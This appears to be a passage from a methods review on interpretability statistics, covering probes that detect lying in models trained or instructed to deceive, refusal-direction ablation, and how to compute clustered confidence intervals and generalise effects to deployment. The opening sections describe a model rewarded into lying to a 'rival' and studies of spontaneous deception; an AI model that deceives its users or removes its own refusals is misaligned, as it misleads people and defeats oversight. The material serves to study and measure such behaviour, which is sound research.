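Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally prompts scored 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

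The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate why it did better. It may also have detected a copy of the bit from the system prompt. However, when an instructed version of the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted on both kinds of prompt stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

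The direction that worked better as a truth probe had less effect on the model's answers. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, when the bit was 1, adding different amounts of the direction fitted on both kinds of prompt moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction moved it between 16% and 93%, but this larger effect may have been a general push towards answering 1, since the steering was the same whatever the true bit was.

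### General and specific truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also found that a probe can fail to transfer even when the information is present in the model. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one type worked well on the others but mostly failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

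A probe trained on a single type of statement also failed when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation, so a probe that detects literal truth should do badly. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on every one, so a shared direction existed even though the single-type probes had failed on these two kinds of lie.

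Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary explained 98%. This is another reason not to infer separate mechanisms from a low cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and a general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the right answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. They also varied by question, averaging about +0.10 and −0.11 where the model was already most confident in the right answer and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one.

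The general direction was good for detection but did not make the model more truthful. However, all the test questions were factual, and the direction also reflected sycophancy, so it might affect sycophantic answers differently.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

For deployment, the lies that matter most are those a model tells without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous set used scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model labelled whether it had. Directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so they share a component but are far from identical.

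Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed examples with 98% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% accuracy on spontaneous examples, and those that classified deception by type correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

Steering gave a different ranking. The table shows the judge's deception scores, from 0 to 100, on the spontaneous scenarios.

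| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed direction subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous direction subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Instructed direction added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous direction added | 45.9 | 87.8 |

Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better, which clearly holds for fabrication. For omission in these scenarios, however, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect both ways.

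The model seldom fabricated without steering, so Luikham also analysed only the scenarios in which it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these responses honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. Some of that 35% may have changed only because Luikham had selected scenarios with a fabricated answer, and the model might not fabricate again in a new sample. The difference from random directions therefore measures the effect better than the raw percentages do.

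The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an accuracy of 53%, barely above chance. A probe performs poorly when the difference in means is small and varies greatly from prompt to prompt, but averaging over many prompts can still recover the direction of that difference. A search for mediators that first discarded every position with a weak probe would have missed these vectors.

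Steering shows that a direction can produce or suppress lies, but not that the model's own lies depend on it. To test for that dependence, researchers could keep the instruction to lie fixed and compute a direction from the cases where the model lied and those where it still answered correctly, which made up a large share of Kumar's data. They could then ablate that direction in scenarios where the model isn't told to lie. If ablation stops the lies told under instruction but not the lies in these scenarios, the direction probably has more to do with the instruction than with deception in general.

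## How should the uncertainty be calculated?

Many of the effects described so far come from about 100 prompts, and another 100 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. A confidence interval shows how different it might be. The usual formula treats the prompts as independent, which makes the interval too narrow when many of them share a template or scenario. A better method is to compute the effect on each prompt, group related prompts into families, and resample whole families. If the claim also covers the search for a direction or layer, researchers have to repeat that search for every resample.

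### Start with the effect on each prompt

The data are the per-prompt effects, which are paired differences. For $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the mean effect is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller who tested the names circuit.) The variance of a difference is

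$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - Y_{\text{abl}}) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_{\text{abl}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Y_{\text{abl}})$$

When two models find the same questions hard, the covariance is positive and pairing narrows the interval. Pairing may narrow it much less when comparing a model before and after ablation. In the invented example from the first section, refusals fell from 95 of 100 prompts to 12. If none of the 12 is a new refusal, the margin of error is 7.4 points with pairing and 7.7 without. If ablation works best on the prompts that the model refuses most firmly, the covariance can be negative, in which case an interval that ignores the pairing will be too narrow.

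When the model samples its replies, the randomness adds noise, so Miller suggests averaging several replies to each question. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two replies per question cut the variance of the mean score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Each question's average still counts as one observation, so ten replies to each of 100 prompts give 100 observations, not 1,000.

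Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce this noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise refuse 60% of the time always refuses. This changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between prompts.

### Find the independent unit

Prompts in the same family tend to show similar effects, so each extra one adds less information than a prompt from a new family. The clustered standard error, a standard correction for this in the social sciences, was brought to model evaluation by Miller. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

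Anthropic's summary of the paper recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage. In a refusal experiment, that unit might be a template, a base request with several rewordings, or a scenario, like the 19 scenario families in *PRISM*. Translations of one request also belong in the same cluster. Some designs group prompts in two ways at once. In the GPT-2 study of gender bias, two prompts can share a profession or a template, so an interval for new professions in new templates has to account for both groupings.

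The number of runs can be much larger than the number of independent units. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how the proportions of two symbols in a prompt affect Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words, and looked for the attention heads that carry this effect. In three of the four orderings they tested, each proportion allows only one sequence of symbols, so the 96 rows of test data for each proportion were copies of a single prompt. Li and colleagues therefore report no confidence interval for new prompts in those orderings.

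### A worked example

Suppose researchers ablate a refusal direction and measure the effect on each prompt as the drop in the model's probability of refusing. They test 10 templates with 50 prompts each, and the 500 effects have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.40. If all 500 prompts were independent, the standard error would be $0.40/\sqrt{500} = 0.018$, and the 95% interval would be $0.60 \pm 1.96 \times 0.018$, or 0.565 to 0.635.

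The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance that lies between templates. It is also the correlation between the effects on two prompts from the same template. If $\rho = 0.3$, the total variance of $0.40^2 = 0.16$ splits into 0.048 between templates and 0.112 within them.

For $m$ prompts from one template, each with variance $\sigma^2$, every pair has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of their mean is therefore

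$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

Averaging over $k$ independent templates divides this variance by $k$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which grouping prompts by template multiplies the variance. Here it is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, so the 500 prompts give about as much precision as $500/15.7 \approx 32$ independent ones. The standard error is $0.40/\sqrt{32} = 0.071$.

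Only ten templates are available to estimate the variation between templates, so the multiplier should come from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. It is 2.262 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of $0.60 \pm 0.16$, or about 0.44 to 0.76. This is more than four times as wide as the interval calculated without accounting for templates. Averaging the 50 effects in each template and treating the ten averages as the data gives the same interval.

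Researchers can estimate $\rho$ from the effects themselves. Let $B$ be $m$ times the variance of the template averages, and $W$ the average variance within a template:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

In the example, $B$ is 2.512 and $W$ is 0.112, which gives $2.4/8.0 = 0.3$.

More prompts from the same templates hardly help. With 5,000 prompts per template instead of 50, the margin of error would shrink only from 0.160 to 0.157. More templates help much more:

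| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 32 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.565 to 0.635 |

To get a margin of 0.10, researchers would need about 22 templates with 50 prompts each, or 1,100 prompts in all. With 10 prompts per template, they would need 26 templates, or 260 prompts in all.

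All of this assumes that the ten templates are a sample from a larger population. If the claim covers only these ten, the variation between them adds no uncertainty, and the interval is about 0.57 to 0.63.

### Predicting the effect on a new template

The interval from 0.44 to 0.76 is for the average over all templates like these. Someone who wants to use the direction on one new template needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the difference between that template and the average. Its variance is the variance between templates plus the squared standard error:

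$$0.048 + 0.071^2 = 0.053, \qquad \sqrt{0.053} = 0.23, \qquad 0.60 \pm 2.262 \times 0.23 = 0.60 \pm 0.52$$

The prediction interval runs from about 0.08 to 1.12, or 0.08 to 1 because the effect can't exceed 1. Ablation could therefore have almost no effect on the next template, even though its average effect is clearly large. Testing more templates would narrow the interval for the average towards zero width, but the templates would still differ from one another, so even with a very large number of them the prediction interval would be about $0.60 \pm 0.43$.

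The calculation assumes that template averages follow a bell curve, but ten templates are too few to confirm this. The interval's upper end is above 1, which suggests that the assumption fits poorly here. If the averages form two clusters, reporting the clusters is more useful.

### Resample whole families

The formulas above suit a simple mean and families of equal size. The cluster bootstrap also handles families of different sizes and statistics other than means. Researchers draw whole families instead of single prompts, keep each prompt's results from both before and after ablation, and recompute the effect. They repeat this process at least 1,000 times and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed effects as the ends of the interval.

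If families differ in size, the researchers have to decide whether to weight prompts equally or families equally, because the two averages measure different things. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for paired, clustered and multiple-comparison analyses of model evaluations, and notes that the library's methods are all decades old.

With few families, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow. In the worked example, it would be about 0.47 to 0.73, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 from the t distribution. Resampling ten family averages slightly understates their variance, and the bootstrap percentiles don't widen the interval for a small sample as the t distribution does.

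*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how often confidence intervals contain the true value. One test used school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%.

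A second test used 40 programming tasks from a few software repositories. Intervals computed by resampling the repositories contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories and 53% of the time with two. With one repository they never contained it, because every resample was identical.

Corrections for small numbers of families, such as the wild cluster bootstrap, still rely on the families in the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. Qiu instead estimated $\rho$ from earlier results and used it to widen the ordinary interval. For scores based on single attempts, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. They did so less often for a score that credits a problem if any of 16 attempts succeeds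 (76% with ten templates).

The intraclass correlation was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.04 for the repositories, so researchers can't assume that a value from one benchmark applies to another. Both figures also describe scores, and a refusal study would need the correlation between the effects of ablation, which could be quite different.

### Repeat the search if the claim covers it

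The bootstrap so far keeps the direction fixed. That is right for a claim about one particular vector, such as "ablating this vector lowers refusal by 0.60". A claim about the method, such as "a direction computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts lowers refusal by 0.60", also depends on which prompts went into the direction. Each round of the bootstrap then has three steps:

1. Resample families in the extraction set and recompute the candidate directions.
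2. Resample families in the selection set and choose the layer and token position again.
3. Resample families in the evaluation set and measure the effect of the new direction.

No family of prompts should appear in more than one of the three sets. If researchers pool all the prompts, resample them and then split the result, copies of one prompt can end up in both the extraction and the evaluation set. Splitting by the wrong unit causes a similar leak. In the mathematics test, Qiu first split the templates at random within each difficulty level, and most of the original questions behind the first part also appeared in the second as easier or harder versions. Qiu then split the data by original question. The leak had made little difference to the main estimates, but Qiu could not have known that beforehand.

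Repeating the search takes a lot of compute. With 100 candidate directions and 32 selection prompts, 1,000 rounds would take 3.2 million runs for the second step alone. Even 20 or 30 rounds would be enough to estimate roughly how much the search adds to the uncertainty, although they are too few for reliable percentiles.

Li and colleagues state that their bootstrap resamples matched pairs of prompts but keeps fixed both the selected heads and the bank of activations that supplies the replacement values. For the ordering with random sequences, where the prompts do vary, the bootstrap gives an interval of 2.55 to 2.80 around a combined effect of 2.69 logits, which applies only to those heads. In an earlier version of the experiment, searches with different random prompts selected sets of heads with an overlap index as low as 5/9, well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest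 for a stable circuit.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues did repeat the search. In each of 99 trials, they randomly swapped the labels "high" and "low" within the pairs, which removes any real link between the symbols' proportions and the labels, and then ran the whole search again. No trial reached the observed effect. With $c$ such trials out of $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{T + 1} = \frac{1 + 0}{99 + 1} = 0.01$$

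So the search is unlikely to find heads this influential by luck. But the test doesn't measure how much the size of the effect would vary if the search used new prompts, which would require the three-step bootstrap.

### Allow for the number of candidates

Testing one candidate direction at each of 32 layers and five token positions takes 160 tests. If none of the directions had an effect, a test at the 5% level would still flag about eight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated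 with whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/160, the next smallest with 0.05/159, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

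These corrections need many trials when the p-values come from shuffled labels. With 99 trials, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so no candidate could pass a threshold of 0.05/160. Reaching that threshold would take 3,199 trials. An alternative is to record only the best candidate's effect in each trial and compare the best candidate's effect under the real labels with those. This is a single test, so 99 trials are enough.

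If the researchers chose one direction on the selection set and tested only that one on new prompts, they don't need to correct for the 160 candidates. If they then test the direction on 11 kinds of request and highlight the kinds with a significant effect, they need to correct for the 11 tests.

### Compare with random directions

An interval that excludes zero shows that the intervention changed the behaviour, but many interventions might do that just by disturbing the model. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions and compare the average effects. The p-value formula above also applies here, with $c$ as the number of random directions whose average effect is at least as large as the real one's. With 30 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

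A random vector of the same length is a reasonable control for steering because it moves the activations just as far, but a random direction is a weak control for ablation. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of an activation's squared length. Llama-3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so ablating a random direction removes about 0.02% of the squared length and will almost always appear to have little effect. Ablating a real direction could have a larger effect simply because it removes more.

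For a stricter control, researchers can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" in the extraction set, compute a direction from the shuffled groups, and choose its layer in the same way as for the refusal direction. They can also use directions from unrelated contrasts, such as long versus short prompts, and select those whose removal takes away about as much of the activation as removing the refusal direction does.

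As matched controls, Li and colleagues used random heads from the same layers as their selected heads and, in a later set of experiments, also heads whose outputs had a similar size. In a test with written reports instead of symbols, ablating eight selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The depth and number of the heads therefore don't explain the effect. The precision of this comparison is unclear because Li and colleagues do not report a bootstrap interval for it.

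*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random weights as another control. This is a good check for a probe, since probes can score well above chance on such networks. It is less useful for refusal, because an untrained network doesn't refuse anything.

### Effects that never occur

Suppose that ablating a direction never changes the model's answer to 100 harmless requests. The standard deviation is zero, so the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, and so does the bootstrap, because every resample also contains only zeros. But a change that occurs on 1% of requests would be absent from 100 of them about 37% of the time. The largest rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

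$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. In general the limit is close to $3/n$.

This holds only if the requests are independent. If the 100 requests come from ten templates and a change would affect every request from a template, there are only ten independent observations, and the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26% of templates.

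Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual formula also does poorly when the observed rate isn't 0% or 100%. In simulations with 100 independent questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 changes in 100 requests, Wilson's two-sided interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

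A real zero-width interval appears in a study from August 2026. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built refusal ablation into the weights of five models, trained the models further and measured how much of the effect survived:

$$\text{preservation} = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts. The intervals below come from resampling the prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt together with its results from all three versions of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation lowered refusal from 96% to 1%, and training on ordinary question-and-answer data brought it back to 51%, so preservation was 0.47, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.57. After training with a reward model instead, refusal stayed at 1%, and preservation was 1.00, with an interval of 1.00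 to 1.00.

The second interval has no width because the additional training did not change the outcome on any of the 100 prompts. The training could still have changed the outcome on up to about 3% of similar prompts, so preservation might be a few hundredths higher or lower. The other intervals could also be somewhat too narrow, since Glass and colleagues treated the prompts as independent, and effects on similar requests may well be correlated. For example, one prompt asks for a way around security measures and another asks for advice on hacking into a bank.

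### Ratios with small denominators

Preservation and proportion mediated are both ratios, so their intervals have to include the uncertainty in the denominator. Researchers should compute the numerator and denominator from the same resample and then divide, as Glass and colleagues did. Dividing the ends of the numerator's interval by a fixed denominator leaves out the denominator's uncertainty.

If the denominator could plausibly be zero, no bounded interval is honest. Fieller's method makes this clear. For an estimated numerator $N$ and denominator $D$, it keeps every ratio $r$ that satisfies

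$$(N - rD)^2 \le t^2\,\big(s_N^2 - 2r\,s_{ND} + r^2 s_D^2\big)$$

where $s_N$ and $s_D$ are the standard errors, $s_{ND}$ is the covariance of the two estimates, and $t$ is the usual multiplier. When $D$ is less than $t$ standard errors from zero, very large values of $r$ also satisfy this, so the data put no limit on the ratio. Researchers can then report the numerator and denominator separately, each with its own interval.

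Li and colleagues set rules for such cases in advance. One of their ratios compares heads found with symbols to heads found with written reports. They report it only when the denominator exceeds 0.05 and the total effect is at least 0.01 logits. If more than 5% of the resamples break either rule, they give no interval. In GPT-2, 9 of the 12 conditions had a usable ratio, and 3 had their interval withheld. These rules prevent absurd values, but a model's average ratio then describes only the conditions with a clear enough effect.

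A small denominator can also make a precisely measured change look larger than it is. Glass and colleagues also steered models towards shorter answers. In Qwen3-14B, steering cut the average answer from 30.8 to 17.1 tokens, and further training raised it to 26.8. Preservation was only 0.29, with a fairly narrow interval of 0.20 to 0.36, but the increase was less than 10 tokens. The same increase would have lowered preservation by about 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering removed about 85 tokens.

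### Variation between runs

Training a model, or finding a direction by gradient descent, can give a different result each time, so bootstrapping the prompts from a single run misses this variation. Glass and colleagues repeated the training with a reward model five times on the ablated Qwen3-14B. The refusal rates were 13%, 14%, 15%, 15% and 16%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

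The standard error from sampling 100 prompts is about 3.5 points at these rates. Variances of independent errors add, so including the 1.1 points of variation between runs raises the total to $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 1.1^2} = 3.7$ points and widens the interval by only about 5%. Glass and colleagues conclude that this variation is too small to matter for their results. Their conclusion is convincing for the condition they repeated, but training barely changed refusal there. Runs may differ more in the conditions where training restored about half of the refusals, and they did not repeat any of those.

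Repeating a calculation that involves no randomness gives no information about the uncertainty. Li and colleagues ran their search with five seeds, and where the prompts were fixed, it selected the same heads every time. As they point out, this doesn't show that the search would select the same heads with new prompts.

### Prompt families outside the data

Bootstrapping can only resample the prompts that researchers already have. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested language models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. They warn that their bootstrap doesn't cover other models, datasets or families of prompts used to elicit the models' confidence.

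Their own results include a narrow interval around a number that would not generalise. When Mistral-7B classified film reviews, its accuracy differed by 50 points between the best and worst of four prompt wordings, with an interval of 45 to 55 points. The interval comes from resampling the 500 reviews while keeping the four wordings fixed. Adding a fifth wording could only leave the observed gap unchanged or widen it, possibly well beyond 55 points.

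The bootstrap also doesn't account for errors in how researchers measure the behaviour. In another test, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of each response, where the models had put their reasoning, so accuracy appeared to fall by 72% to 88%. Every interval for the drop excluded zero. When they searched the same responses for the final answer, about 94% of the lost accuracy came back. A refusal study that counts stock phrases can go wrong in the same way, and adding prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Checking a random sample of responses by hand would reveal the problem.

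## How can one tell whether an effect will hold in deployment?

A deployed model receives many prompts unlike those in the test set. The effect in deployment is the average effect of an intervention over the prompts that the deployed model receives in a stated period. The model must be the same as in the test, and so must the intervention's vector, layer, strength and token positions. A prompt here means the model's entire input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the output of tools. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines the separate problem of whether a finding carries over to a different model.

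### What each kind of evidence supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its example is refusal.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
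| Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new adversarial prompts |
| On one prompt where refusal failed, what change would have restored it? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

The deployment claim belongs on the second rung of the causal ladder because it is about the average result of an intervention. A typical ablation experiment already provides this kind of evidence, but on the wrong prompts. Counterfactual evidence, from the third rung, wouldn't fix that. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for simple cases, since researchers can rerun a prompt with the same random numbers and see whether the refusal returns.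 But doing this for 100 test prompts only shows what happens on those 100 prompts.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. Generalising from a single distribution of prompts was a common pattern. The estimate of half depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

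### Reweighting by deployment shares

If researchers know what kinds of prompt a deployed model receives, they can estimate the effect within each kind, or stratum, and average the results using the deployment shares as weights. This is the mixture calculation from the second section with the weights taken from deployment. In an invented example, the test set consists mostly of single messages, but the product's users mostly have long conversations:

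| Kind of prompt | Share of test set | Share of deployment | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 80% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Late in a long conversation | 15% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| With tools | 5% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average over the test set is 0.63. The estimate for deployment is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.43, and if the strata are independent and the shares exact, its standard error is

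$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2} = \sqrt{0.009^2 + 0.040^2 + 0.020^2} = 0.046$$

The 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.52. Reweighting made the estimate more relevant to deployment but less precise, since the standard error of the test-set average was only 0.027. Extra test prompts would help most if they were long conversations, which contribute about 77% of the variance.

Researchers in other fields have worked out when such a calculation is valid. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population that researchers can observe but not experiment on. Their "selection diagrams" show what two populations share and where they differ. For some diagrams no transfer is possible, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for identifying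 them.

Reweighting prompts relies on two assumptions. The first is that the average effect within each stratum is the same in deployment as in the test. The strata must therefore separate prompts by whatever changes the effect, which may be the answer format or the system prompt rather than the topic. A "deception" stratum would probably violate this assumption if the test prompts told the model to lie and the deployment prompts didn't, because directions derived from instructed and spontaneous lies behaved so differently in Luikham's experiments.

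Without intervening on the model, researchers can partly check whether an effect measured in one stratum will hold in deployment by comparing the model's refusal rates on test and deployed prompts in that stratum. Suppose ablating the feature lowers the refusal rate on test prompts by 70 percentage points, and the unmodified model refuses 90% of the test prompts but only 40% of the deployed ones. The effect can't be as large in deployment, because ablation can lower the refusal rate there by at most 40 points. Similar refusal rates would be reassuring, but the effect of ablation could still differ.

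The other assumption is coverage, meaning that the test includes some prompts from every stratum that occurs in deployment.

### When the test covers only part of the traffic

Suppose that the test covers 70% of traffic, with an average effect of 0.50, and that researchers know nothing about the other 30%. The effect on a single prompt can be as low as −1, if ablation causes a refusal, or as high as 1, if it removes one. The overall effect therefore lies between

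$$0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$$

This range comes from not knowing the effect on the uncovered kinds of prompts, so testing more prompts of the covered kinds can't narrow it. Sampling error widens it further. If the estimate of 0.50 has a margin of error of 0.10, the range becomes −0.02 to 0.72.

Logs of the unmodified model's replies can narrow the range of possible overall effects without new ablations. If the model refuses 10% of the uncovered prompts, ablation can remove refusals from at most 10% of them and add refusals to at most 90%. The effect on uncovered traffic is then between −0.90 and 0.10, and the overall effect is between 0.08 and 0.38, a range half as wide as the original.

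The range would shrink to between 0.35 and 0.38 if ablation never caused a refusal, but it can. In Ivanova's study, ablating the Bashkir direction more than doubled the refusal rate on Bashkir prompts.

### Leaving out whole families

Some kinds of prompt appear only after release, so nobody can test them in advance. Researchers can simulate this with the prompts they have. They set aside one prompt family, compute the direction and choose the layer using the others, and measure the effect on the family they set aside. They repeat this for each family.

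A random split of the prompts is a much easier test, because most evaluation prompts will come from the same families as prompts in the extraction set. It's also important to report the result for each family. If the effects on five families are 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, the mean is 0.51, even though the direction had almost no effect on one of the five families. The spread across families is a rough guide to how much the effect could vary on a new template, which the previous section's prediction interval estimates with a formula.

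The prompt families should be as broad as the change that researchers expect in deployment. If a product is about to launch in new countries, they should leave out one language at a time rather than one template.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests steering methods on several kinds of outcome and finds that steering often keeps its intended effect on prompts from outside the original distribution. This is somewhat encouraging, but it allows for exceptions such as the prompt family with an effect of 0.05. All the families in such a test may also share something that deployed prompts lack. Researchers tend to write complete, correctly spelled requests with one clear purpose, and leaving out one family of these at a time shows little about whether the effect will hold when a user pastes in half an error message.

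### Logged conversations

Real conversations avoid some of these problems. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, from a website where people try out and compare models. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how asking a model for one style affects other styles. The study took 10 conversations on each of 10 topics and kept only the first message of each conversation.

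These choices give a varied set of prompts, but not a sample of traffic. Each topic has the same weight however often people ask about it, and the set includes only the first message of each conversation. Researchers could reweight the topics afterwards, but that wouldn't recover the later messages.

The people who use such websites are also unusual, since many of them are there to test a chatbot. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), a similar collection called WildChat may contain extra toxic content because its users are anonymous, and many of its prompts resemble safety tests. The paper still uses WildChat as a rough stand-in for deployment, which is reasonable when nothing better is public. But older chat logs are a poor guide to agents that work for hours with tools. OpenAI, in a post on long-running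 models, recommends that evaluations match the distribution and length of real deployment runs, but for most products only the developer has the logs to do that.

### Rare behaviours

If one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, a random sample of 10,000 logged messages contains about ten of them, too few to measure an effect on refusal. Researchers therefore collect extra examples of the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* tests ablation on prompts meant to elicit the behaviour that ablation should suppress. OpenAI's LASER method uses classifiers and reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for safety evaluation. OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed, and reports that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

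Enriched samples like these can still give an estimate for all traffic if researchers record how they chose the prompts. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of messages, and ablation lowers refusal by 80 points on a random sample of the flagged ones. Flagged messages then contribute 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 points to the overall effect. The researchers also test 1,000 random unflagged messages and see no change. By the rule from the previous section, ablation could still change refusal on up to about 0.3% of unflagged messages, in either direction, so the overall effect is between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

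The 80-point and 0.8-point figures are both correct, but the first is more useful for understanding how refusal works, and the second for estimating how many replies will change. The small random sample of unflagged messages also matters, because the harmful requests that a classifier misses may well have unusual wording, and the effect could be different on them.

### Screening prompts for responsiveness

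Some studies keep only the prompts on which the intervention works. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours in three models. They tested the steering vectors on six prompt sets, including coding problems, angry customer messages and borderline-harmful requests.

A candidate set of prompts had to pass two checks: steering a behaviour had to change a judge model's score for that behaviour on those prompts, and the change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest side effect in a trial run. The steering vectors also had to pass a test, and only 47 to 52 of the 67 did, depending on the model.

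There are good reasons for this screen. A prompt about tardigrades can't show whether a de-escalation vector works, because it gives the model no angry customer to calm down. Ong and colleagues also didn't look at the final side effects when they chose the prompts. But the screen limits the claim to vectors that work, on prompt sets where they work. It may also make side effects look milder than they are, because it rejects prompt sets on which a side effect rivals the intended effect. Even so, 33% to 50% of the tested behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect.

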